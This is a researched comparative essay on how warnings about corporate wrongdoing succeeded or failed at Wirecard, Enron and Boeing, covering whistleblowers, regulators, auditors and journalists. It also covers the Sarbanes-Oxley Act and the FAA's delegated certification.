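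In September 2016, a whistleblower also wrote to the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a small private body staffed by accountants, which was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts. Under Germany's two-stage system at the time, FREP examined company accounts first, and BaFin could step in if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had serious doubts about FREP's work.

The whistleblower questioned how Wirecard's subsidiaries accounted for money owed to merchants. A payments company collects money from card networks and owes it to merchants, so what it is owed and what it owes should be roughly equal. In Wirecard's group accounts for 2015, both figures were €334 million. But in subsidiaries that used outside partners, such as those in Dubai and Ireland, the matching debts to merchants seemed to be missing. FREP closed its examination three months later and found no errors.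 ESMA concluded that FREP should have examined these allegations more thoroughly and sceptically. FREP did not select Wirecard for examination again until 2019, although the German business magazine *Manager Magazin* published its own doubts about the accounts in February 2017.

EY, Wirecard's auditor, also knew of the allegations. It looked into the Indian deal in several successive audits and did extra checks on Singapore for the 2018 accounts. Wirecard published those accounts with EY's unqualified approval on 25 April 2019, a day after the FT reported how much of the profit came from the three partners. A group of opposition parties in the German parliament later criticised EY for trusting the company's explanations instead of insisting on solid proof. Cansel Kiziltepe, a member of the governing Social Democrats, agreed that EY ["could and should have noticed"](Daily Herald) the fraud.

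### Gill's mother and the Financial Times

After he left Wirecard, Gill wanted to find another job and forget about the company, but in October 2018 his mother, Sokhbir Kaur, began trying to contact journalists. She was an experienced banker who had raised him alone in Singapore's subsidised housing. She had read McCrum's earlier articles, so she approached the FT and arranged a first meeting at Changi Airport. Gill was horrified when he found out, but decided he would have to take part for the fraud to be properly exposed. Kaur came to later meetings with him and insisted that the reporters protect him.

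Gill says that Wirecard could still have kept him quiet by leaving him alone. Instead, he said, it gave him bad references, and some job interviews felt like attempts to trap him into breaking his confidentiality agreements. He didn't think the police would believe that a large company was trying to destroy him. The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, after he had left. He has since suggested that governments set up an agency outside the police where frightened employees can ask what to do.

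The first document Gill sent McCrum was the law firm's report. It was marked "legally privileged", which Wirecard's lawyers might have used to get a court to block publication. McCrum looked for the same facts elsewhere and found them in a slide presentation by another Wirecard lawyer, which did not have that marking. The FT published its first article on the Singapore forgeries on 30 January 2019 and two more in the following days.

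Wirecard called the report false and defamatory. A few days later Braun accepted the gist of it but told analysts that he had "substantial doubt about this whistleblower's story" and suggested that someone had leaked the documents with malicious intent. The leaker's motive would have mattered more if readers had only the leaker's word, but the claims came from a law firm that Wirecard itself had hired.

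The reporters then turned from Singapore to Wirecard's partners. Stefania Palma, McCrum's colleague, visited one partner's office in Manila and found it shared the space with a tour bus company. Nobody there seemed to process payments. In October 2019 the FT published internal Wirecard documents listing 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through Al Alam. Eight had stopped trading by the time Wirecard recorded business for them, and another 15 told the newspaper they had never heard of Al Alam.

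### Why BaFin pursued the critics

BaFin did not simply ignore the allegations, as the dates in ESMA's review make clear.

| Date | BaFin's action | Whom it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2019 | Opens a market manipulation investigation | Short sellers, in connection with the FT articles |
| 15 February 2019 | Asks FREP to examine the 2018 half-year accounts | Wirecard |
| 18 February 2019 | Bans short selling of Wirecard shares for two months | Short sellers |
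| 10 April 2019 | Files a criminal complaint | Market participants and two journalists |
| 15 October 2019 | Asks FREP to consider the new allegations about Dubai and Ireland | Wirecard |
| 2 June 2020 | Files a criminal complaint over misleading statements about the KPMG audit | Wirecard |

BaFin passed the accounting questions to FREP, which had about 15 staff and later decided to wait for an audit that Wirecard had commissioned. BaFin itself pursued the critics, and it seems to have misread the trading. Short sellers would have bet against the shares before an article, and the price would have fallen after it, whether they were feeding reporters lies about an honest company or had worked out that Wirecard was a fraud. To tell which was true, someone had to find out whether the contracts and customers were real.

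By banning short selling, the regulator also told investors, in effect, that it thought the critics were the problem. Elisabeth Roegele, the BaFin director who dealt with the ban, worked on it from Friday 15 to Monday 18 February, according to SdK (2021), a German shareholders' association. Members of parliament later questioned her about it for more than seven hours.

The parliamentary inquiry heard about 100 witnesses. FDP, Linke und Grüne's *Sondervotum* (2021), a dissenting opinion by three opposition parties, contains the most detailed criticism of the short-selling ban. The parties called the ban unlawful and said it rested on an invented story. Wirecard had told the Munich prosecutors that FT staff wanted to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join the attack on the company, and that Bloomberg was now demanding €6 million from Wirecard to refuse. The prosecutors passed this to BaFin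 without checking it. The sources were Marsalek and a British drug dealer with a conviction for money laundering. In her fax, a senior prosecutor described Marsalek as Wirecard's "Chief Compliance Officer".

The opposition had a political reason to be harsh, because the finance ministry oversaw BaFin and the minister, Olaf Scholz, was running for chancellor that year, as BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* pointed out. But the charge about the fax is specific and fits the order of events. If it is right, the executive who had taken over Gill's investigation also supplied the story that persuaded the regulator to act against the people reporting on Wirecard.

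ESMA's review is more measured and narrower. It covered the supervision of accounts but not the ban on short selling, which ESMA had itself approved. It concluded that BaFin and FREP should have extended their examination to the partner business well before October 2019, since the FT had questioned that business in March. Teams inside BaFin did not always pass articles and complaints to the staff who supervised accounts. Some employees who monitored the market for abuse had traded in Wirecard securities. ESMA also noted that BaFin and FREP thought they needed strong evidence before reporting accounting fraud to prosecutors. BaFin, however, had reported two FT journalists within about ten weeks of the newspaper's first article on Singapore.

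### Detectives, references and fear of hacking

Gill suspected that people were following him, and his neighbours told him that strange men had taken an interest in his flat. For years afterwards he was frightened when the lift passed his floor and rattled the door, a fear he admitted was not particularly rational. The evidence that he was under surveillance is weaker than in Erika Cheung's case at Theranos, where it included an addressed envelope. His forced resignation is easier to connect to his report, because it followed months of conflict over the investigation.

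The reporters faced a larger operation. McCrum said the newspaper discovered about 30 private detectives in London who were trying to record its staff talking to sources and to find evidence of collusion with short sellers. He also described an alleged offer of a $10 million bribe to the FT. The company managed to get the reporters investigated by their own employer as well as by the regulator. The FT commissioned an outside investigation of its reporting, which cleared McCrum and found no collusion or journalistic wrongdoing.

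The FT feared hacking enough to change how its reporters worked. McCrum wrote in a windowless room on a laptop that could not connect to the internet, and he avoided hotel wifi in Singapore. These precautions are good evidence of this fear, but not of a successful attack. They also give some idea of the effort it took to handle an insider's documents safely, which Gill could not have done by himself.

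He fought back in a small way, joining Twitter anonymously to contradict Wirecard's statements and helping the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, with critical articles in German. He later regretted insulting ordinary investors who had honestly believed in the company.

### KPMG's audit and the missing money

Six days after the FT published the list of Al Alam's supposed clients, Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the managers of a German company, appointed the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG worked from the end of October 2019 until April 2020. To test the partner business for 2016 to 2018, it needed records of the transactions, the partners' contracts with merchants, and bank evidence for the trustee accounts. According to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), the firm had received none of them. The partners held the transaction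 records and had not cooperated.

Wirecard's managers did not help KPMG much either. They handed over some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. The company blamed the pandemic for the late documents. Geoffrey Smith wrote on Investing.com that management also failed to give KPMG a declaration that its information was complete.

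KPMG confirmed payments of €85 million from two partners to Wirecard, but the trustee accounts were supposed to hold about €1 billion. It also found €250 million in unsecured credit lines from Wirecard to the partners.

On 28 April 2020 Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. KPMG had also been unable to establish that the revenue existed. Both statements could be true because KPMG could not find forgeries in bank statements it never saw. EY had seen a draft the day before and warned Wirecard that, on paper, KPMG could not account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit, according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*.

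In its next defence, *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard insisted that the partner revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. It listed the contracts, invoices and balance confirmations it had given KPMG, but a fraud of this design would produce the same kinds of documents. KPMG wanted the underlying transactions and evidence from the banks, and Wirecard could not supply them.

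During its audit of the 2019 accounts, EY told Wirecard on 16 June 2020 that the banks supposedly holding €1.9 billion for the company had said the confirmations of the money were forgeries. Wirecard announced on 22 June that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency three days later. BaFin had told FREP's examiners as late as 14 May that it had no substantial doubts about how they were handling the case.

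### The trial in Munich

Braun has been in custody since the summer of 2020. He went on trial in December 2022 with Bellenhaus and Wirecard's former chief accountant. Prosecutors accuse the three of false accounting, organised fraud, market manipulation and breach of trust, according to Söller's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Marsalek fled in 2020, and reporters for ZDF and *Der Spiegel* traced him to Moscow, where he was living under a false identity.

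Everyone at the trial accepts that there was a fraud, but the defendants disagree about who committed it. Braun says that the partner business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this theory speculation. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), he said that extensive investigation had produced no sign that the partner business existed or that anyone had embezzled its profits. The court warned Braun that it could confiscate nearly €39 million from him if it convicts him.

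The evidence about Braun's own knowledge is less complete. finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) reported in November that no document had yet proved his involvement beyond doubt, and that the chat messages on his phone were missing when he gave it to prosecutors. Bellenhaus supports the prosecution's case on all essential points and called the company's figures "synthetic fictions". But he stands to receive a lighter sentence for confessing, so the judges have to weigh his testimony carefully. Braun says he would not have put most of his own fortune into Wirecard shares if he had doubted the business.

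The court has not convicted Braun. It planned to hear a full day of closing remarks from him before the judgment on 14 January 2027, but finanzen.at noted that further delays were possible.

The verdict will affect how to interpret Gill's experience. If Braun knew about the fraud, a complaint that got past Marsalek would have reached another participant. If he didn't, Marsalek may have kept the chief executive uninformed for a while, but by February 2019 Braun was discussing the whistleblower's documents with analysts, and he chose to attack the person who had leaked them.

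### Which step was decisive

Gill's documents had no effect while they stayed inside Wirecard, where managers had the law firm's findings for months and suspended nobody. The 2016 whistleblower's warning to an official body was not enough either. The FT, Zatarra and *Manager Magazin* all raised doubts publicly between 2015 and 2017, but without inside documents, and Wirecard still joined the DAX in 2018.

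The articles of early 2019 were based on documents, but they did not bring the company down. Wirecard corrected a small sum, BaFin banned short selling, and EY approved the accounts. The October article was harder to answer because it concerned the core of the business and anyone could check it by telephoning the listed customers. It led almost immediately to the KPMG investigation. The documents behind the article may not have come from Gill, whose evidence mainly concerned Singapore. McCrum has said that each published story brought in more whistleblowers, so Gill's decision to speak probably helped the newspaper even where his own documents did not.

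KPMG could not compel anyone to hand over documents. But Wirecard's own supervisory board had appointed it, which made the missing bank records very difficult to dismiss as an invention of short sellers. EY then had to decide whether to sign another set of accounts after KPMG had said publicly that it could not confirm the money. This probably made EY less willing to accept the usual confirmations, although the banks' answer finally ended the matter.

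The October 2019 publication is therefore the strongest candidate for the decisive step. Without it, Wirecard would have had much less reason to appoint KPMG, and EY might have approved the 2019 accounts as it had the earlier ones. The company would probably have failed eventually, since prosecutors say it was losing money and surviving on bank loans. But it was still borrowing, and a later collapse would have left its lenders and shareholders with larger losses.

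## Enron: a warning that stayed inside the company

Enron's pipelines, power plants and energy trades were real, unlike the cash Wirecard reported, which probably did not exist. But some of Enron's investments had lost a great deal of money, and the company used partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to keep those losses out of its accounts. Many employees knew roughly how this worked, and several objected. One of them, an accountant named Sherron Watkins, took the problem to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001, less than four months before Enron went bankrupt.

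### Insuring losses with Enron's own shares

Enron owned stakes in young technology and energy companies and had to record a loss when their value fell. A company can hedge against such losses by paying an outsider to cover them. The outsider then bears the loss, so the company can fairly report none. Enron bought its hedges from entities called the Raptors, which belonged to LJM2, one of Fastow's partnerships. The Raptors had almost nothing to pay with except Enron's own shares.

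Suppose Enron holds an investment worth $170 million, and a Raptor promises to cover any fall below that. The investment drops to $70 million. Enron records a loss of $100 million, but it also records the $100 million that the Raptor now owes it, so its reported profit doesn't change. The Raptor holds 2 million Enron shares worth $80 each, or $160 million in total, and can pay by handing over 1.25 million of them. But those shares came from Enron, so Enron's shareholders bear the loss. If Enron's share price halves to $40 before the Raptor pays, the Raptor's shares are worth only $80 million and it can't pay in full.

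Watkins described the transactions under oath in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). By August 2001 the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and had no other business that could earn the money to repay it. Enron had used them to offset $500 million of losses in 2000. One hedge covered a technology company called Avici at about $170 a share, although Watkins thought an unrelated firm would have offered $120 at most. That hedge made Enron's broadband division appear to have lost $50 million to $60 million in 2000, when the true figure was more like $250 million.

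Fastow's partnership, LJM2, took little risk. It put money into each Raptor so that the Raptor would count as separate from Enron, but it got at least that much back from an initial trade in Enron shares. Enron's main law firm, Vinson & Elkins, recorded this in a letter of October 2001, which *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reproduced for law students.

The board knew that Fastow ran the partnerships, and in 1999 it twice waived the company's code of ethics to let him. It told the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to review each deal, and the audit committee to review them all once a year. The audit committee spent 10 to 15 minutes a meeting on them, according to HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron's board*. A special committee of the board later investigated, and its *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) concluded that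 the controls were inadequate and that the idea of doing deals of this size with the finance chief was itself flawed.

### The treasurer, the risk staff and an auditor

Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer, objected in early 2000 to Enron employees having to negotiate against LJM while Fastow, who ran LJM, evaluated their performance for pay decisions. According to Watkins, McMahon told Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, that he could not stay as treasurer unless this changed. Within days or weeks, Skilling asked McMahon to join a new venture. Ben Glisan, who by Watkins's account had helped devise the Raptors, became treasurer.

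Skilling told Congress that he and McMahon had discussed only pay. McMahon's version is more credible, because before the collapse he told Vinson & Elkins that he had raised the conflict with both Skilling and Fastow and that it was still unresolved when he changed jobs. He also told the firm that he knew of no deal in which the conflict had cost Enron money. The move is hard to call a punishment, because Enron gave him another senior post, but it removed a critic of Fastow from the treasury.

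Vincent Kaminski, who led a research group in the risk department, advised against Fastow's first hedge in 1999. He later testified that Skilling moved the group out of the department after complaints that it was acting like the police. Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, disputed some of the accounting for the partnerships. Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained about him.

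In early 2001, Enron's risk staff wrote in an analysis that the new Raptor structure passed risk back to the company's shareholders by diluting their shares. But when Watkins offered to fax her concerns to the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, he said he would rather not see them.

Watkins found the flaw in only three or four weeks, and colleagues explained the arrangement to her without embarrassment. Many assumed that some accounting rule must allow it, since Andersen and Vinson & Elkins had approved it. Others were afraid. When Ray Bowen, a finance executive, criticised the partnerships, Fastow berated him so loudly that people stopped discussing the subject. People at Enron knew about the problem, but Watkins thought none of them would have gone over Skilling's head while he was in charge.

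### Watkins writes to Lay

Watkins had spent eight years as an Andersen auditor before Fastow hired her in 1993. She began working for him again in June 2001, reviewing assets that Enron might sell, and found that the Raptors' losses were coming back to Enron. She didn't confront Fastow or Skilling because she expected to lose her job and achieve nothing.

Skilling, by then chief executive, suddenly resigned on 14 August, and Lay took over again. Watkins sent Lay an unsigned one-page letter warning that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Two days later she identified herself to the head of human resources, who encouraged her to see Lay. She also went to Rex Rogers, one of Enron's lawyers. He asked how she could possibly be right when Andersen and Vinson & Elkins had staked their firms on the advice.

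She met Lay on 22 August for a little over half an hour and gave him several memos. One quoted a manager who wished Enron would get caught because it was "such a crooked company", and Lay winced when he read it. He asked whether she had gone to the SEC or the press. She had not, and she agreed to give him time to investigate. He promised to do so and to move her out of Fastow's group. That month he was telling the press that Enron had no accounting issues, according to Salon's *Ken Lay* (2002).

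Watkins thought Lay was honest and that others had deceived him. In October she gave him a plan for restating the accounts and publicly blaming Skilling, Fastow and the company's advisers. A jury later found Lay guilty of fraud.

### Vinson & Elkins reviews deals it had worked on

Watkins had asked Lay not to use the law firm Vinson & Elkins because it had approved some of the deals, but Enron hired it anyway. Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, agreed with the firm that it would not second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyse every transaction or carry out a full search for evidence. It would only decide whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a wider investigation. Enron's lawyers set these limits before the inquiry began, whereas Wirecard's managers took over an inquiry after it had found forgeries.

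The lawyers interviewed Fastow, other current Enron staff and two Andersen partners, but no former employees and no outsiders who had dealt with LJM. They asked the people who had designed or approved the arrangements whether the arrangements were sound. Watkins had complained mainly about the accounting, and because the lawyers assumed the accounting was correct, they were unlikely to confirm her complaint.

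Her evidence had weaknesses. She had repeated two rumours, and she admitted to the lawyers that she had no first-hand knowledge of either. Max Hendrick, a partner in the firm, later testified that many of her concerns came from office gossip and footnotes in the accounts, as Graczyk reported in *Outside law firm probed complaints*.

One rumour Watkins raised was that LJM had received a cash fee that repaid everything it had invested in the Raptors. The lawyers found that the management fees were far too small for that, but they learned from Fastow that the initial trade in Enron shares had repaid LJM's whole investment. They still treated her allegation as baseless, although she was wrong only about how LJM had recovered its money.

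On 15 October the firm advised that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation, but it warned of bad publicity and lawsuits. Under the heading "Potential Bad Cosmetics", it noted that the Raptors might be unable to pay and that people might ask who would bear the loss, which Watkins had told Lay to find out.

The next day Enron announced a large quarterly loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. The cut came from an accounting method for the Raptors that Andersen had recommended and then decided was wrong, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Watkins asked the lawyers why Enron was unwinding the deals if the accounting had been appropriate. They told her it was a business decision.

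Vinson & Elkins had once collected as much as $40 million a year from Enron. Hendrick testified that the firm would have had to withdraw if Enron had needed a more extensive inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron's Law Firm Conducted Cursory Probe, Witness Says*. Recommending one would have meant inviting another firm to examine Vinson & Elkins' own work for a very valuable client. Even if Vinson & Elkins acted in good faith, I think Enron should have chosen a different firm.

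At the end of October the board formed the special committee, which hired a new law firm and new accountants. The committee took about three months to confirm Watkins's analysis of the Raptors, and by then Enron was bankrupt.

### Legal advice about dismissing her

Two days after Watkins met Lay, Carl Jordan, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, emailed a colleague of Derrick's with advice on two subjects. The first was how to treat Watkins if she stayed. Jordan (2001), in *Confidential Employee Matter*, recommended that Enron give her a comparable job at comparable pay, keep her report confidential and tell the people she had accused not to harm her.

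Jordan's second topic was the risk of firing her, which Enron had asked him to cover. He wrote that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers, but that an employee could sue if an employer fired her for refusing to do something illegal. Her lawyers could then demand the company's accounting records. She might also go to the SEC. He suggested that Enron hold off promising her protection from retaliation if it might later dismiss her for making the report.

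Billy Tauzin, the Republican who chaired the House committee, took the email to mean that Enron was considering firing Watkins, according to Fox News' *Enron Got Advice on How to Deal With Inquisitive Employees*. A cautious employer might ask the same question to avoid a mistake, and half the email is about treating her properly. But by 30 August Fastow had learned that she wrote the letter, and the head of human resources told her that Fastow wanted to fire her and seize her computer. Enron gave Fastow the computer after letting her move her files to a new one.

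She kept her job and got the transfer she had asked for. Her lawyer said there had been no retaliation, although someone close to her said colleagues had made her feel like an outcast, according to Time's *Person of the Week*. She was frightened enough to ask the company's security staff for advice, but she said Fastow had never behaved violently. The harm was slight compared with what Theranos did to Cheung and Shultz. Jordan's email suggests that the risk that Enron's accounts would be examined in court protected her better than Texas law did.

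### Whether she was a whistleblower

A Time writer argued that Watkins "never really blew a whistle", because a whistleblower would have written to the Houston Chronicle. James Greenwood, who chaired the House hearing, praised her but said she was not a whistleblower "in the conventional sense". The public learned of her letter when congressional investigators released it in January 2002, about six weeks after the bankruptcy. She had sold $31,000 of Enron stock in late August 2001 and about $17,000 of options in early October. She attributed the later sale to panic after the September 11 attacks and said she routinely diversified her holdings.

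She told Congress that she had kept her warning inside the company because she didn't want to hasten its collapse and feared other employees would blame her if she did. She hoped Enron could restate its accounts calmly while it arranged new financing. That was reasonable in August if Lay was willing to act. It was much less reasonable after the law firm's report, but she still went back to him.

Watkins was a whistleblower by the definition used here, since Lay had the power to act on what she reported. The Government Accountability Project's *Sherron Watkins* credits her disclosure with eventually leading to an SEC investigation, and Time claimed that her letters set off the events that brought Enron down. Neither account explains how a letter that outsiders had not seen could have had these effects.

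Sherron Watkins most plausibly influenced events through Andersen, Enron's auditor. She had called a former mentor there, who alerted senior colleagues, and Vinson & Elkins later gave Andersen her letter. This may have encouraged the auditors to examine the Raptors more closely. But Enron's falling share price was already making the Raptors unable to pay, so Andersen would probably have had to re-examine them anyway.

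Her letter was more useful as evidence, because it made it hard for Lay to claim that nobody had warned him. She testified at the trial of Lay and Skilling, as the Los Angeles Times' *Whistle Blower Recounts Enron Tale* (2006) reported. The jury convicted both men in May 2006. Lay died before sentencing, and the judge vacated his conviction.

### Short sellers, reporters and a run by creditors

Outsiders had begun to doubt Enron a year before Watkins wrote. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil reported in a Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal that energy traders were booking profits from their own estimates of what long-term contracts were worth. James Chanos, a short seller, read the article and studied Enron's accounts. He thought its returns were poor for the risks it took, and he could not make sense of its disclosures about deals with a senior officer's partnerships. He began betting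 against the shares that November. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in Fortune whether Enron was overpriced.

Because these critics relied on public documents, they could show that the accounts were hard to understand, but not that Fastow's hedges gave Enron no real protection. The board didn't treat the Fortune article as a reason to investigate, and Enron could tell investors that its critics had misunderstood a complicated business.

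The Journal's reports in October 2001 had more effect. Enron's shares closed at about $33 on 16 October, almost unchanged, although Lay had told analysts about the $1.2 billion cut that day. Over the next three days the Journal connected the cut to Fastow's partnerships and reported that he had made millions from them. On 22 October Enron disclosed that the SEC was asking about the partnerships, and its shares fell by about a fifth. Two days later it replaced Fastow with McMahon, the treasurer who had objected to the partnerships.

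Enron was unusually vulnerable to a loss of trust. It needed large credit lines to settle its energy trades each day, and some of its debts would fall due early if its share price and credit rating dropped far enough. On 8 November it said it would restate four years of accounts. Later that month a rescue merger with a rival, Dynegy, failed, and rating agencies cut Enron's debt below investment grade. Watkins compared Enron's collapse to a run on a bank.

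The creditors' withdrawal brought Enron down, but they were reacting to information that others had exposed. The Journal's October reports were probably the decisive step. Investors had barely reacted to Enron's own announcement, and the reports linked the equity cut to the finance chief's private dealings. The SEC inquiry then made the story much harder to dismiss. The case for crediting the newspaper is weaker than at Wirecard, though, because Enron's losses had already forced it to disclose part of the damage. Without the Journal, the collapse might have come some months later, after more investors had bought the shares.

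### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and independent directors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after another large accounting fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up a way to receive complaints about accounting, including confidential, anonymous ones from employees. The committee must also be able to hire its own lawyers and advisers. An employee in Watkins's position could therefore write to the audit committee instead of the chairman, and the committee could choose a law firm that had not worked on the deals.

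Section 806 addressed the gap in Texas law that Jordan had described. It bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or certain other frauds. It covers reports to federal agencies, Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company with authority to investigate. An employee complains first to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Section 806 does not mention reports to journalists, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a newspaper. Section 1107 makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence.

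The act assumes that independent directors will take a complaint seriously. It bars audit committee members from accepting consulting fees from the company, which addressed one problem at Enron, where some directors had financial ties to the business. But independence would not have been enough at Enron. The audit committee's chairman was a former accounting professor, and in February 1999 its members heard that Enron's practices were "at the edge" of what was acceptable. At a meeting in early October 2001, directors learned of an anonymous employee's letter and an $800 million charge from ending the Raptors. The directors whom the Senate subcommittee interviewed still left that meeting thinking the company was on track.

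A complaint sent straight to the audit committee might have made a difference, because the directors would have had Watkins's full argument and a duty to deal with it. But they would still have had to doubt executives they had trusted for years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also largely preserved shareholders' power to choose directors, so a controlling founder can still replace committee members who pursue a complaint against her, as long as the replacements meet the independence test.

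## Boeing: safety warnings at a company without a controlling owner

Boeing had no founder in charge and no controlling shareholder. Its aircraft had carried passengers for decades, and nobody accused it of inventing customers or cash. The central criminal charge was that it had conspired to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, by misleading the agency about software on the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

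Some Boeing employees had raised concerns about the software before the crashes, and others had warned about the factories. The case therefore helps test whether warnings can fail at a company where no founder holds voting control.

### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made it less stable in certain flight conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

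The MAX had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could pull it up again, but the software could keep pushing it down for as long as the false reading lasted. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times in about six minutes on the Ethiopian flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Comparing the two sensors would have shown that they disagreed, though not which was wrong, and the software could then have switched itself off.

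Pilots could stop MCAS by using two switches to cut electrical power to the tail surface. A day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches, and the next crew did not know about it.

Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave it more power over the tail at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

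Boeing had a large financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

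### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to check parts of a new airliner's design on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. Boeing paid the employees who did this work, and they worked alongside the people whose designs they were checking. The FAA therefore depended on Boeing for much of the checking as well as for information.

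Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the survey to the House committee. Those who did not reply may have had different experiences, but Boeing's managers had evidence of the problem more than two years before the second crash. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees only in June 2019 and March 2020.

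The committee documented four cases in which representatives failed to act for the FAA. In one, Boeing discovered in August 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. A representative agreed to postpone the fix until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety. The committee acknowledged that some of the four cases broke no rule.

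Reporting to the FAA directly might not have worked either. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff in 2020, 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety problems. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, for example over the 787's lightning protection. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is often harsh, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's emails and test records.

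Congress ordered an outside review of delegated certification in 2020. In February 2024, the review panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers on safety (Koenig, 2024). Boeing had by then reorganised its certification unit to give managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate against the unit's employees through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom Boeing sends on unpaid leave (FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

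In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague thought the plane did not meet the standards.

### Engineers who asked about the actual fault

The warnings closest to the cause of the crashes came from engineers the committee did not name. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative again raised the issue of faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concern. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so,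 except that a pilot could fight the software and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, while FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four. He called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four representatives knew of it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

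These engineers raised technical questions with colleagues and did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The committee described no retaliation against them. The answers may have satisfied some of them. Engineers also ask thousands of questions while designing an airliner, and the important ones are easier to pick out after a crash. But fear may also explain the representatives' silence, since more than a quarter of those who replied to the 2016 survey were afraid to report pressure.

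Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced that simulator result. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. If he was telling the truth, the warning never reached the top, so nobody there had to suppress it. At Theranos, by contrast, Tyler Shultz's warning reached Elizabeth Holmes.

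### Curtis Ewbank's ethics complaint

In 2013 a Boeing engineer suggested adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX, a system Boeing had already installed on the 787. It calculates an aircraft's speed from other data and compares it with the measured speed, which can reveal a faulty sensor. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might lead the FAA to require simulator training.

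Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint about this decision in 2019, after the second crash. He said managers had cared more about cost and schedule than safety. The New York Times and the Seattle Times reported on the complaint that October. By then, federal investigators were already looking into the aircraft.

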